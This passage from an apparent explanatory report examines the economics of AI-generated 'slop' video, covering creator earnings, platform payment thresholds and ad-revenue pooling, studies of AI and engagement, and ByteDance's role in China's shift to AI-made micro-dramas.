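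Some kinds of video have since become much quicker to make. In September 2026, makers began using Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, to write programs that draw explanatory videos frame by frame, without a video generator. *After One-Click Video* (2026) reports that its team used to spend five days on a five-minute science video and can now make three to five videos in a day. One team member checks each video, but anyone can use the method without checking the results. Tutorials and ready-made "skill packs" for it soon appeared on every platform.

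Some evidence suggests that creators can make up for the weaker appeal of AI videos by posting more. *Scale over Preference* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese video platform with over 400 million daily users. Several of the researchers work for Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. The team matched 2,497 creators who had just begun using the platform's AI tool with 2,497 similar creators who had not. Over two months, the AI users typically posted about four more videos each, and the two groups received about the same total views. In a separate comparison, viewers were 7.6 percentage points less likely to watch an AI video past the platform's minimum time than a similar video made without the tool.

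These creators were ordinary users of an AI tool, and they made only four extra videos in two months, far fewer than 50 a week. They also gained no views overall, so the extra videos were worthwhile only if the tool saved them enough time or money. The study does suggest that the strategy has a limit, because the total engagement that makers of AI videos received grew more slowly than the supply of those videos. In terms of the formula, p falls as more people copy the same idea.

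### Is testing a skill?

The study of Chinese makers describes their skill as "operational mastery", which means knowing how platforms, algorithms and production tools work and using that to get views. Tang argues that creativity moves from having an original idea to testing many ideas quickly. This seems to describe how makers spend their time. It is harder to know how much of their success comes from the testing, because anyone who posts 50 videos a week will have some lucky hits and may credit their method.

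Suppose a maker is choosing between ten formats. Each clip has a 5% chance of becoming a hit in one format and a 0.5% chance in the other nine, but the maker doesn't know which format is the good one. Testing each format with 20 clips at $1 each costs $200. The good format has a 64% chance of producing at least one hit. Each poor format has about a 10% chance, so on average nearly one of the nine will produce a hit too. The maker could easily conclude that the wrong format works.

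Makers can learn more than this from their figures, since a clip that fails may still hold viewers longer than another. But the example shows why copying is attractive. If a format has hundreds of successful clips, other people have already tested it on a much larger scale, so the copier doesn't have to. This helps explain why feeds fill up with near-identical videos.

Content farms already worked from templates more than ten years ago, as *After One-Click Video* notes, and chose their topics by advertising price.

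### Why makers abroad want American viewers

Making clips also takes time. In the invented example, if each clip takes ten minutes, the 200 clips take about 33 hours and the $200 profit comes to $6 an hour. Few Americans would find that attractive, but it is good money in many countries. Earnings also depend on who watches, because advertisers generally pay more to reach Americans, who have more to spend, than to reach Indians or Filipinos. If a successful clip earns $200 with American viewers and $40 with Indian viewers, and one clip in 100 succeeds, the average clip earns $2 with Americans but only 40 cents with Indians, which is less than it cost to make. The work is therefore most attractive to people in low-wage countries who post for viewers in high-wage countries.

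In August 2024, 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* reported that Facebook was paying people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for bizarre AI images. They had learned the method from YouTube influencers and from guides sold on Telegram, a messaging service. Some posted dozens of images a day and made a living from the engagement, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook's Twisted Incentives Created Its AI Slop Era*.

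Creators changed subjects to follow demand. When pictures praising Elon Musk became popular, one Indian tutor's YouTube page filled with lessons on "USA CHANNELS", according to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Elon Musk-Themed A.I. Slop*. In November 2025, 404 Media's *America's Polarization Has Become the World's Side Hustle* argued that the platforms' own payment programmes were funding a similar trade in American political content.

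Makers need not share the views in their posts or even understand them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) describes a man in Pakistan who has made thousands from Facebook pages that spread racist videos to British viewers. Before generative AI, this would have required some command of British politics and idiom.

Makers who post less can also earn well. Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a 21-year-old computer science student in the Philippines, makes one or two clips a day about a kitten and his muscular father. Each takes an hour or two, using ChatGPT to create the characters and Kling, a Chinese video generator, to animate them. Garilao told NPR that YouTube advertising had brought in $9,000 in May 2025 (MPR News, *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views*). That was more than a year's pay in the kind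 of job he expected to get after graduating. He considers the work creative and fun, and now answers people who call it slop with a heart emoji, because their comments count as engagement.

Americans also make AI slop. FlowingData's *Business of making AI slop videos* quotes a Washington Post report on a 20-year-old in Florida who took a break from college to work on her AI video accounts. A maker in Arizona, whose AI video of a kangaroo at an airport went viral, said he had earned $15,000 in commissions in three months.

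### How many accounts can earn from views?

TikTok pays only accounts with at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past month, and only for videos of at least a minute. Of the 354 accounts that AI Forensics tracked, 129 had enough followers, 89 of those also had enough views, and 62 of the 89 had posted at least one video that was long enough. Most of the accounts' videos ran for only five to eight seconds, and only 13% qualified for payment.

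Stanusch and colleagues found the accounts by watching AI videos to the end and skipping everything else, so that TikTok's algorithm recommended more of them. This method would rarely find accounts whose videos the algorithm never promotes. The sample therefore probably overrepresents successful accounts, and the share that qualifies for payment is likely even lower among AI-video accounts as a whole.

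The length rule also raises the cost. At the prices in the report, a minute of generated video with sound cost between $4.80 and $24, several times as much as a single short clip. One maker stretched the material by running two versions of the same 35-second story back to back, in which children fall into a hole and are buried in cement until a cat rescues them.

Posting more did not reliably bring more views. The correlation between new posts and views was only 0.20, and none of the ten busiest accounts was among the ten most viewed. Half of the ten busiest repeatedly posted similar clips of sexualised women or girls, though the sampling method had favoured such accounts. The ten most viewed accounts mostly posted cute animals, toddlers and sensational stories, and one of them got 98 million views in a month.

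Success rates also varied widely among the ten busiest accounts. At one, only 1 of 187 videos passed 10,000 views, while at another 119 of 136 did. Posting more gives a maker more chances, but each video's odds seem to depend heavily on its subject and the account's existing audience.

The report calls these accounts "agentic", meaning that AI tools do most of the work with little human involvement. Its main evidence is the way they post, but the active accounts averaged about one new video a day, a pace Garilao keeps up while studying for a degree. Some accounts may well run almost by themselves, but frequent posting doesn't prove it.

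### Supplements, clicks and scams

Makers who earn little from views can use them to sell something. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements*, published in July 2026, describes how Harry Chang, a YouTuber from New Zealand, made a clip advertising a liver supplement from a company called Rosabella. He took the script from another TikTok account and changed it to suggest that people in Africa or Asia had long used the product. He generated video of a woman reciting it on a stage and of a second woman, in a surgical mask, pointing at her and telling viewers to listen. He made the speech with a voice generator and joined the parts in ordinary editing software. The clip had 1.3 million views, and Chang earned a commission when anyone bought the supplement through the attached TikTok Shop link.

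Chang says the video made $67,420. If so, it earned about $52 per thousand views, and a maker who earns that much needs very few successes. Chang recommends selling health products to older Americans, who he says worry about their health and have no free healthcare. He gives his AI characters older faces because buyers trust people their own age.

Rosabella organized AI video production much like a factory. Its founder, Luca Washenko, said in a recruitment video that the company had paid creators over $400,000 in a month. A job advertisement asked for editors who could each produce ten AI videos a day from preset scripts. The busiest account in the AI Forensics sample posted at a similar pace, with 374 videos in 31 days, so a person may have run even that account.

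In February 2026, Humann, a rival supplement company, sued Ambrosia Brands, which is behind Rosabella. Humann alleges that Ambrosia coached creators on a private Discord channel and that the creators used invented doctors to make unfounded medical claims. Ambrosia replies that Humann has shown no facts suggesting Ambrosia induced the videos. Rosabella had earlier told 404 Media that it did not use AI-generated accounts. 404 Media considered it unclear whether the practice was illegal. Separately, the US Food and Drug Administration had announced a recall of a Rosabella product over drug-resistant salmonella.

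Other accounts promote products in similar ways without any known link to the manufacturer. 404 Media's *AI-Generated Pro-North Korean TikToks Are Also Bizarre Ads for Supplements* describes slideshows about North Korea that promoted an anti-ageing pill. One slideshow had more than 3 million views. Media Matters, an American media watchdog, found AI-generated influencers giving made-up testimonials for an anti-bloating product. With AI, scammers don't have to find a real person's video to steal. In a cruder version that Media Matters reported in 2021, sellers edited their products into real people's weight-loss videos.

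Selling products does not guarantee success, however. Stanusch and colleagues found 12 accounts that posted advertisements or sponsored content, including two that had switched to promoting health supplements. Views of both fell steeply after the switch, apparently because people who had followed them for entertainment had little interest in supplements.

Other makers earn money by sending readers to websites full of advertisements. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, traced one set of such posts, hoaxes about American celebrities, to a loose network of hundreds of Facebook pages, apparently run mainly from Vietnam. One still image, posted as a silent video with a false rumour about the widow of the basketball player Kobe Bryant, drew more than 36 million views in four days.

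### Selling the method

Many makers also earn money by teaching. Xiaonan charges for access to a chat group where he shares his best prompts, headlines and hashtags, and he sells classes with two partners. In Futurism's *Smooth Sloperator*, Cunningham, who runs AI pages on Facebook, advises a group to target devoted fans and women over 50. He expects older users not to realise that the pictures are AI-generated.

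Software companies sell to the same customers. Yapper, a website that promises "viral" AI content, offers tested prompts with a direct connection to video generators. Its home page displays reviews from satisfied users, but at least two of these reviewers promote Yapper on their own profiles. Thirty-eight of the accounts that AI Forensics followed had advertised AI tools or courses in their profiles.

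Teaching people to make AI slop, or selling them software for it, is a safer business than making it. Someone who sells a prompt gets paid even if the resulting video gets no views. Sellers therefore gain from making success look likely, and a large income is the best advertisement.

### Why published incomes mislead

Most of the publicly known incomes come from makers who have succeeded, and some of them were recruiting when they shared their figures. Xiaonan announced his $5,500 during a live tutorial with more than 1,000 viewers. Chang put his earnings in the titles of videos that teach his method, and Washenko quoted Rosabella's payments while inviting people to work for it. Garilao was not selling a course, but $9,000 was the most he had ever made in a month, and he credited it partly to adding characters from a popular meme.

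Other figures are guesses. Willison (2024) quotes a 404 Media passage in which an Indian tutor looks at an AI picture of a man being eaten by bugs and, based on its 700 likes, says that its owner "must have earned $100" from it.

Accurate earnings figures can still mislead. Suppose 1,000 people take a course, ten of them earn $5,000 a month and the rest earn nothing. The average is $50 a month, but the seller can show ten genuine bank statements for $5,000. A newcomer would also need to know what the other 990 earned to judge whether the work pays.

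The Chinese makers had less reason to exaggerate to researchers than to paying students, so their figures are more believable. But those figures describe "some creators", and people who have given up are harder to find and interview. Xiaonan told Tang and Wikström that many of his students were housewives, college students or unemployed. One maker, a stay-at-home mother, found the work more pleasant than driving passengers or delivering food because she could do it at home with only a phone. Others evidently did not earn enough from it to live on. "Some of us also do Uber driving or street vending," one said.

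## Why do platforms recommend it and pay for it?

Because a recommendation algorithm ranks videos by predicted engagement, it can show one to millions of people without any information about whether AI made it or whether it is any good. A very simple version might use this score:

score = chance of watching to the end + 5 × chance of commenting

Suppose a platform scores each video by adding the share of viewers who finish it to five times the share who comment. If 30% of viewers finish a cooking lesson and 1% comment, it scores 0.35. If 30% also finish an AI-generated video of a kitten with human hands, but 4% comment, mostly to say that it is fake, it scores 0.50 and appears above the lesson. The weight of five is invented, and real systems use many more signals, but any system that counts comments regardless of their content will reward complaints. Facebook (2026) tells creators that reactions,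 comments and shares can increase a post's distribution and so its earnings.

### How a feed fills up

Nobody can be sure how people will react to a new video, so a platform can show it to a small group first. The algorithm then shows it to more people only if that group watches it.

Suppose people film 100 videos on a subject, and five of them hold the attention of the test group. Other people generate 5,000 AI videos on the same subject, and only 1% succeed. There are now 50 successful AI videos and five successful filmed ones, so users see mostly AI videos, even though each was only a fifth as likely to succeed.

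The algorithm in this example has no bias towards AI. AI videos made up 98% of the uploads but only 91% of the successes, so the test worked against them. They gain an advantage in the next round, when makers abandon the 4,950 failures and generate thousands of copies of the 50 that worked. If 4% of 5,000 copies succeed, there will be 200 popular AI videos. The copies also have an advantage before anyone has seen them, because the algorithm can predict that people who watched one dancing cat will watch another. People who film their videos can also copy a success, but they can't make thousands of copies in a few days.

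Facebook advises all creators to experiment with different kinds of content, notice what performs well and make more of what their audience loves. This is reasonable advice for creators such as comedians, but slop makers use much the same method.

DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a high-volume, low-cost operation of more than two dozen linked channels. The channels imitated news reports with synthetic presenters and automated narration, and sometimes reported attacks that never happened. They copied one another's material and posted in sync. The view count shows that this approach can attract views, but not how many came from recommendations.

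Kapwing's test of 500 videos in one YouTube feed can't show whether YouTube recommends slop on purpose. SlashGear's *Study Shows Nearly A Quarter Of YouTube Videos Fed To New Accounts* nevertheless concludes from it that YouTube exposes new users to slop "intentionally". Kapwing itself said that only Google could tell whether the slop in its feed came from the algorithm's design or from the number of such videos that people upload.

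### What the platforms pay for

Platforms sell advertising around other people's posts, so they compete for the people who make them. According to Meta's *Creator Fast Track* (2026), Facebook paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025, 35% more than the year before. It paid 60% of that for videos and the rest for photos, text posts and Stories, which disappear after a day. A creator can therefore earn money from a single AI picture, which costs even less to produce than a video.

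Meta also offers established creators from other platforms three months of guaranteed pay. Those with at least 100,000 followers on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube can get $1,000 a month, and those with more than a million can get $3,000. In return they must post at least 15 videos in 30 days. The videos can be AI-generated as long as they are original to the creator, according to The Next Web's *Facebook will pay TikTok and YouTube creators up to $3,000 a month*. Each of Xiaonan's six TikTok accounts would have enough followers to qualify.

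Most accounts have to qualify before they can earn anything from views. YouTube sets thresholds for long videos and Shorts, while Facebook's main programme is by invitation. A 2026 guide by Toptal, a marketplace for freelancers, lists the same thresholds that TikTok (2024) announced.

| Platform | Requirement to join | What earns money |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 1,000 subscribers, plus either 4,000 hours of viewing in a year or 10 million Shorts views in 90 days | Advertisements on long videos, and a share of pooled advertising revenue for Shorts |
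| Facebook | An invitation | Views of at least five seconds, excluding repeat views |
| TikTok | 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in 30 days | Views of more than five seconds, on videos of at least a minute |

From February 2027, YouTube will require new applicants to have 8,000 hours of viewing or 20 million Shorts views. Channels already in the programme will earn from Shorts only while they have at least 10 million views over the previous 90 days. This will hurt makers who spread their clips over many accounts, since six channels with three million views each will earn nothing from Shorts, even though the same 18 million views on one channel would qualify. The change will barely affect the largest slop channels. Three Minutes Wisdom has averaged about 14 million views per video, so one typical video could be enough to meet the 90-day threshold.

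### Why an American view is worth more

Advertisements in the Shorts feed run between videos and don't belong to any particular one, so YouTube pools the revenue and divides it according to each creator's share of the views in each country. In YouTube's hypothetical example, advertisements in one country earn £100,000 from 100 million views in a month, and £10,000 of that goes on music licensing. A Short with one million views is allocated 1% of the remaining £90,000, or £900. Its creator keeps 45% of that, which is £405.

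If advertisers in another country had paid a tenth as much for the same number of views, the maker would get £40.50. YouTube's *Understand ad revenue analytics* says rates differ because advertisers choose which countries they want to reach and compete harder for some than for others. Facebook also says that pay varies with the viewer's region. TikTok's formula factors in how long an account's audience spends watching advertisements.

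YouTube excludes reposted clips and fake views from these payments, but every view that counts earns the same amount, whether the Short took a minute to generate or a month to film. YouTube's own share also stays the same however the pool is divided. If a Short's maker hasn't qualified for payment, YouTube keeps the revenue or spends it on music licensing, so it has no immediate financial reason to stop recommending slop from small channels.

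Rates for long videos can look higher than they are because advertisers pay per advertisement and many views include no advertisements. In another of YouTube's examples, a video has 5,000 views and shows 2,000 advertisements, for which the advertiser pays $7, or $3.50 per thousand advertisements. A creator who keeps 55%, the usual share for long videos, receives $3.85, or 77 cents per thousand views.

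TikTok creators typically earn $0.40 to $1.00 or more per thousand views, according to a calculator cited in Backstage's *6 Ways to Cash in With TikTok's Creator Rewards Program*. A minute of generated video cost $4.80 to $24 in autumn 2025, so at those rates a creator would need roughly 5,000 to 60,000 views that earn money to recover the cost.

### The $117 million estimate

Kapwing estimates that 278 slop-only YouTube channels together earn $117 million a year, according to the Daily Dot's *Make it stop*. This is the best-known figure for what slop earns on YouTube, and it would average about $420,000 per channel.

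These revenue figures are estimates and don't come from payment records. Kapwing looked up each channel on Social Blade, which estimates a range of yearly revenue from the channel's annual views and typical advertising rates. Kapwing then took the midpoint of each range and added them up. Its highest estimate for a single channel was $4.25 million a year, for Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about a realistic monkey in human situations.

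A midpoint can seem more precise than it is. If the estimate for a channel ran from $500,000 to $8 million, the midpoint would be $4.25 million, but the owner might have earned only $500,000. An average rate also ignores differences between countries, so it probably overstates the income of a channel with mostly Indian viewers. Kapwing adds the caveat "if they're monetizing" because it did not know whether YouTube was paying these channels. But the total leaves out sponsorship and sales. Three Minutes Wisdom, for example, had what appeared to be an affiliate link to Coupang, South Korea's largest online retailer.

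Dividing the $117 million by the channels' 63 billion views gives $1.86 per thousand views, but this rate is unreliable because the money is for one year and the views are for each channel's whole life. A channel that has had a billion views a year for three years and earns $1 per thousand makes $1 million a year. Dividing that by its three billion lifetime views gives 33 cents per thousand, a third of the true rate. For a new channel, the same calculation can give a rate that is too high. If a channel has 250 million views after three months, an estimator may project a billion views and $1 million for the year, and dividing that $1 million by the views so far gives $4 per thousand. Kapwing's list includes both old and new channels, so correcting the $1.86 would require a yearly view count for each one.

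The 63 billion views are also few by YouTube's standards. YouTube says people now watch Shorts more than 200 billion times a day, so the lifetime views of all 278 channels equal less than eight hours of Shorts viewing at the current rate. The comparison is rough because other channels post slop too, but it suggests that YouTube could lose every channel on the list without much effect on its revenue.

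### Does AI content get more engagement?

The most detailed evidence on whether AI helps a post get engagement comes from LinkedIn. *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) covers 995,629 public posts of at least 50 words, written by 420,288 people between June 2025 and February 2026. The researchers used a detector called EditLens to score each post from 0 to 1 by how heavily AI seemed to have written or edited it, and they measured engagement as reactions plus comments.

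Comparing different authors would be misleading, since a famous executive gets more reactions than a student whatever either of them writes. The researchers therefore compared each post with others by the same person. They could do this for 559,149 posts by the 106,968 authors who had at least two. In simplified form, their model was:

log(1 + engagement) = author's usual level + β × AI score + adjustments

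The estimate of β, adjusted for the month, the day of the week and the author's number of followers, was 0.152, so a post that scored 0.1 higher than the author's other posts received about 1.5% more engagement. Comments rose slightly more, by 1.9%. The median post in the full collection had 76 reactions and comments, so the difference is about one extra reaction. Even going from the lowest possible score to the highest would add only about 16%.

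Wu and colleagues then asked whether ten features of the posts could account for this: length, links, hashtags, emoji, bulleted lines, positive or negative tone, a closing question, and requests to comment, share or follow. For each feature, they multiplied its association with the AI score by its association with engagement. For length, multiplying 0.291 by 0.31 gives about 0.09, or 60% of the 0.152. Links accounted for another 34%, because AI-assisted posts contained fewer of them and posts with links got less engagement. The requests and closing questions together contributed 5%, while the remaining features had a slight effect in the opposite direction.

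The ten features accounted for 92.4% of the association, and the remainder was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For comments, they accounted for 72.4%, and a small association remained. AI-assisted posts seem to have done better mainly because they were longer and had fewer links, not because LinkedIn users preferred AI's prose. People can write such posts without AI, but AI may be what makes a busy person's posts longer, in which case the length is part of AI's effect.

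The researchers also followed 44,936 authors over time. Those whose average score rose by at least 0.1 between the first and second half of their posting history gained 5.6% in engagement per post, against 1.9% for those whose score barely changed. Authors whose score fell by at least 0.1 lost 6.4%. Authors whose scores rose also posted 10.7% more often, but this may not mean that AI made them more productive, because those whose scores fell also posted 4.5% more often. Authors whose scores barely changed posted less. When the researchers included authors with only two or three posts, the extra engagement gain for authors whose scores rose, compared with those whose scores barely changed, shrank to 0.9 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

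None of this proves that AI caused the extra engagement, because users chose when to use it. Someone might ask a chatbot to polish a long post announcing a new job, then share a routine link the next day without help. The announcement would get more reactions because friends want to congratulate her. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that people may use AI more on the posts they most want to succeed.

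The detector's errors could also explain part of the association. It classed 6.6% of posts written before ChatGPT's release as AI-generated, so it mistakes some human writing for AI's. If it is more likely to flag long, carefully structured human posts, those posts will make AI look more successful than it is. The study also measured reactions and comments but not how many people saw each post, so it can't show whether LinkedIn's algorithm promoted AI-assisted posts or readers responded to them more often.

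Randomly assigning access to AI in an experiment avoids the problem of authors choosing for themselves whether to use it. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (Shen, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) cites an experimental study of 680 Americans in which AI tools increased engagement and the volume of content but lowered the content's perceived quality and authenticity. A platform that measures only engagement and volume would count that as a success.

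### Platforms that make AI video themselves

The large platforms now supply AI tools for making content as well as an audience for it. Making a clip with Veo in YouTube Shorts is free for the user and gives YouTube another video to recommend. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, has compared generative AI's potential for video to what the synthesizer did for music. However, Shi and colleagues' study of a Chinese platform suggests that more videos do not necessarily mean more viewing.

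In September 2025, two companies went further and opened feeds of only AI video. Meta added one called Vibes to its Meta AI app, where people can generate clips or alter other people's, then share them on Instagram and Facebook. A few days later, OpenAI released a separate app for its Sora 2 model. It resembled TikTok, except that the app generated all the videos. Users could insert themselves and consenting friends into them.

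Shen and colleagues analysed 254 comments on 41 Sora videos. Many viewers wanted the prompt so they could try it themselves. Sora encouraged people to "remix" one another's clips, so copying a successful one took almost no effort, but some users accused others of stealing their prompts. Others suspected the commenters were bots. Several expected the clips to fool people on Facebook, and one predicted a video would "do numbers" there. The researchers chose videos with at least ten comments and ignored very short ones, so the study shows the range of reactions but not how common each was.

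OpenAI closed the Sora app in the spring of 2026, possibly because of its costs rather than a lack of demand. A feed of only AI video costs much more to run than an ordinary one, so it could lose money even with a devoted audience. People who post AI clips on TikTok have usually paid to generate them, whereas OpenAI bore that cost for Sora's free users. At the prices per clip that Stanusch and colleagues estimated, generating the roughly 22 million videos a year on Sora's public feed would cost between $18 million and $55 million. OpenAI's own costs were presumably below retail prices, but it also had to generate all the clips that users never published.

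### Reasons for a platform to want less of it

Slop can also cost a platform money, though more slowly. Suppose it keeps each user watching for an extra minute a day, which brings in one cent of advertising, or $3.65 a year. If a user is otherwise worth $50 a year, the platform loses money overall once slop drives away about 7% of its users. A two-week test would detect the extra minute, but people who are getting tired of a feed may take months to leave, so a platform that relies on short tests will tend to underestimate the damage. Shen and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the research company Gartner in which half of respondents wanted to limit their social media use because of misinformation, toxic users and bots. But many people who say this never do it, and those complaints are not specific to AI.

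Kapwing reports that YouTube also worries advertisers will feel devalued if their ads appear beside slop. YouTube refuses to pay for content that breaks its rules on what is suitable for advertisers, but those rules don't address this problem well, because slop such as a repetitive kitten video can comply with them.

Checking videos is expensive too. YouTube uses software and human reviewers to assess each channel that applies for payment. This typically takes about a month, and some channels need several reviews because the reviewers disagree. Payment thresholds reduce the work by limiting it to channels that have already found an audience. Even with more than three million members in the programme, reviewing channels takes far less work than checking every upload. If a reviewer earns $20 an hour and spends three minutes on a clip, the review costs $1, about as much as the clip cost to make.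 At that rate, reviewing seven million AI videos a day, the rough estimate given earlier for TikTok, would cost about $2.6 billion a year. Software is much cheaper, but it can't easily judge whether viewers will find a video worthless.

### Do feeds give users what they choose?

The platforms' main defence is that their systems reward what people like. Facebook says its programme pays for "the engaging content your community loves". Mohan argues that a video is no better or worse for being 75% AI-generated rather than 5%. He told *Wired* that what matters is that "it was done by a human being".

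This argument has some merit. People choose to watch videos of a cat betraying her partner, and if a platform removed everything that educated adults found stupid, it would remove a great deal that other people enjoy. Mohan's point is also a reason not to treat a careful AI film as slop. But people chose the prompts for most slop too, so his test does little to distinguish it from careful work.

The weakness in the defence is that a feed records users' choices only among the videos it offers. A user who watches a strange clip for six seconds to work out whether it is real produces a paid view on Facebook. They might have preferred a feed without such clips, but they cannot express that by swiping through videos one at a time, and users complain that the "not interested" button does little.

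A platform could test its defence that people want what it recommends by giving a random group of users a feed with much less AI video for six months. If those users watched less, rated the feed worse and quit the platform more often than everyone else, that would be good evidence for the defence. If they watched slightly less but rated the feed higher and were less likely to quit, the defence would fail, even though the original feed produced more watch time every day.

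## How did AI take over China's short-drama production?

ByteDance recommends AI videos and pays for them, as other platforms do, but in China it also helps make them. It owns a leading video generator and a very popular app for micro-dramas, which are serials made for phones, with dozens of episodes of a minute or two each. In 2025, crews in several Chinese cities were filming these dramas with actors almost around the clock. By the spring of 2026, AI was generating most new micro-dramas.

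### Cheap drama before AI

Micro-dramas grew out of advertisements for online novels. Around 2020, marketers began filming a novel's most dramatic scenes as one-minute videos, with a link to pay for the next chapter. *短剧凶猛，三次洗牌* (2026), Huxiu's history of the business, traces the dramas' style to these advertisements, which had to keep people watching past the third second and end where they would want more. *Werewolf exes and billionaire CEOs*, an article by University of Sydney researchers, compares the format to a cheesy television film "delivered in one-minute bursts".

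An early hit, *Wushuang* (August 2023), is about a jilted man who suddenly becomes lord of the Dragon Hall. Its 94 episodes total about 140 minutes. The crew filmed it in ten days for less than 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), and viewers paid 100 million yuan in eight days to unlock episodes. But more than nine-tenths of that went on advertising, and the profit was only a few million yuan. Producers decided how much to advertise by testing. If 10,000 yuan of advertising brought in 12,000 yuan from viewers, they would spend 100,000 yuan next. They stopped when viewers' payments no longer covered the advertising, often within two weeks.

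ByteDance shifted the cost of short dramas from viewers to advertisers when it launched Hongguo as a separate, free app in August 2023. Hongguo gives producers and rights holders a share of the advertising revenue. In September 2026 the app had 203 million daily users, Huxiu reports, more than the video services iQiyi, Youku, Tencent Video and Mango TV combined. China has about 850 million micro-drama users, and more than 600 million of them watch in a given month, according to *广电总局：中国微短剧用户规模达8.5亿，月活用户超过6亿* (Yang, 2026).

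To get enough dramas, Hongguo also guaranteed production companies a fixed fee for each title. Smaller companies got 200,000 to 350,000 yuan (roughly $30,000 to $52,000), according to *红果收紧中小短剧保底补贴* (Yun, 2026). The company did the filming and later received a share of the revenue, while Hongguo controlled the script and the copyright. A company that got 300,000 yuan and spent 250,000 made 50,000 yuan even if nobody watched.

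With so little risk, companies expanded as fast as they could hire. *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the work spread across several cities. Hengdian specialised in costume drama and Zhengzhou in modern stories, while Xi'an companies ran many productions at once. Zhoutu Culture, in Zhengzhou, was making up to 200 dramas a month at its peak. It needed luxury cars as props so often that it bought three, because renting would eventually have cost more.

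Sixth Tone's *China’s Short-Drama Boom Was Built on Speed. Then AI Got Faster* follows Li Jun, a director who works with Zhoutu. In 2025, a drama of about 100 minutes cost her around 300,000 yuan and took seven or eight days to film. Her core crew of about 30, plus roughly ten people for stunts and effects, routinely worked 14 to 16 hours a day, so making them work faster would have saved little.

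### February 2026

Comic-style AI dramas had taken off in 2025, according to Caixin's *China’s Short-Drama Makers Rush to Ride AI Boom as Production Costs Plunge* (2026). The Next Web's *China built the AI content factory that Silicon Valley imagined* reports that AI titles took 38 places in a chart of the top 100 micro-dramas in January 2026, up from seven a year earlier.

In February, ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, a model that generates video realistic enough to pass for filmed drama and costs about 1 yuan per second. The same month, Hongguo began withdrawing guarantees from many small and mid-sized live-action producers. One such company then stopped filming almost entirely and turned to AI comic dramas, its owner told the Chinese outlet LatePost. A filming base in Xi'an that had often hosted seven or eight crews at once was less than half booked in March, according to Yicai Global's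 *China's Mini-Drama Film Bases Feel Pressure as Producers Pivot to AI*. Zhoutu's output fell to about 30 dramas a month, and an AI studio took over the space where Zhoutu had kept 20,000 costumes.

ByteDance did not present the cuts as a choice of AI over actors. In March, Li Liang, a vice-president at Douyin, called the change an adjustment and said that spending on live action would rise, according to DoNews' *红果短剧*, a running list of news about the app. Later that month, Hongguo's chief editor promised to spend over 40% more on content in 2026. People familiar with the decision told LatePost that it was meant to stop small contractors from making dramas for less than the guarantee and pocketing the difference. That may well be true, but a platform that can get cheap dramas from AI studios also has less reason to tolerate such contractors.

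The new model and the cuts arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. The cuts probably explain why live action collapsed so suddenly. Zhoutu had almost no work for nearly two months from mid-February, which is too soon for audiences to have abandoned actors. Live-action releases recovered in the second quarter, when ByteDance pledged 1.5 billion yuan for them, though some of the releases were projects that had been shelved.

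Seedance is the reason so many producers switched to AI instead of making fewer dramas. Without a guarantee, they faced the same odds as people who post AI clips. When only a few titles succeed, a cheap drama can be worth making even if an expensive one that viewers like just as much is not.

### One company at every stage

An AI studio can now make and release a drama almost entirely through ByteDance. It can adapt a story from Fanqie, ByteDance's app for online novels, generate the video with Seedance, publish the drama on Hongguo and promote it with clips on Douyin. ByteDance sells the advertising and pays the studio a share.

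Caixin's *How AI Took Over China's Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026) also lists ByteDance's cloud service, Volcano Engine, which supplies the computing power, and its advertising business, Ocean Engine. Both mentions come from an AI-generated summary attached to the article. The summary may be unreliable, because its timeline contains only news about Ukraine.

This arrangement also shifts risk to the studio. In 2025, Hongguo often paid producers before anyone had watched their dramas, but a studio that uses Seedance has to pay ByteDance upfront. If the drama fails, the studio loses its money, while ByteDance has still been paid for the computing.

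Studios have other suppliers, however. Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026) lists Kuaishou's Kling, ShengShu's Vidu and MiniMax's Hailuo as rival generators that professionals use, and Tencent opened its own AI drama platform in September. Video also takes up a fairly small part of ByteDance's computing. In October, a company spokesman said about 10% went into training and running video models.

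### From a trend to a finished episode

Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* describes how Qidian Interactive, a studio in Wuxi, makes short dramas with its own production system, Yudian. An employee types the word "script", and within seconds the system produces an outline based on popular dramas and recent viral trends. After a team leader checks the outline, the system drafts the dialogue and a shot-by-shot storyboard.

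Staff create characters, places, objects and lighting and save them in a digital library to reuse in later scenes and other dramas. For the heroine of one romance, they asked for more skin texture and "natural imperfections" to make her look less artificial. A plug-in lets them position people and furniture in three-dimensional space, which gives the video model a map of each shot.

They then write prompts that describe the footage shot by shot. One prompt, for a fight in a watch repair shop, covered 15 seconds of an episode. The first shot it described was a three-second medium shot, through a 35mm lens, of a man roaring and lunging for a pocket watch.

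Even a precise prompt may not produce a usable shot. People in the industry call generating video "drawing cards", and some studios employ "card operators" who do nothing else. Huang, who works for a company in Shanghai, usually generates a shot three to five times. A sofa with one seat may have two in the next shot, or its leather may turn to fabric. She can reduce such errors by giving the model reference images, but she still has to check every result.

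A separate model scores each Qidian project on more than ten criteria, including whether the cliffhanger is strong enough, whether emotions build at the right pace and whether content reviewers might object to anything. It isn't clear how well these scores predict what people will watch, and doing so is probably hard. Li, the director in Zhengzhou, has seen dramas she polished carefully do badly and ones she rushed become hits.

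At Qidian, three groups of one or two people typically make each drama. The first builds the characters and settings, the second generates the footage and the third edits it. By June the studio was finishing four or five dramas a day, each with 30 to 44 episodes. Chen Jie, a project director, used to review about 20 shots in a week. He now looks at dozens or even hundreds in a day, and said he was "almost numb to it now".

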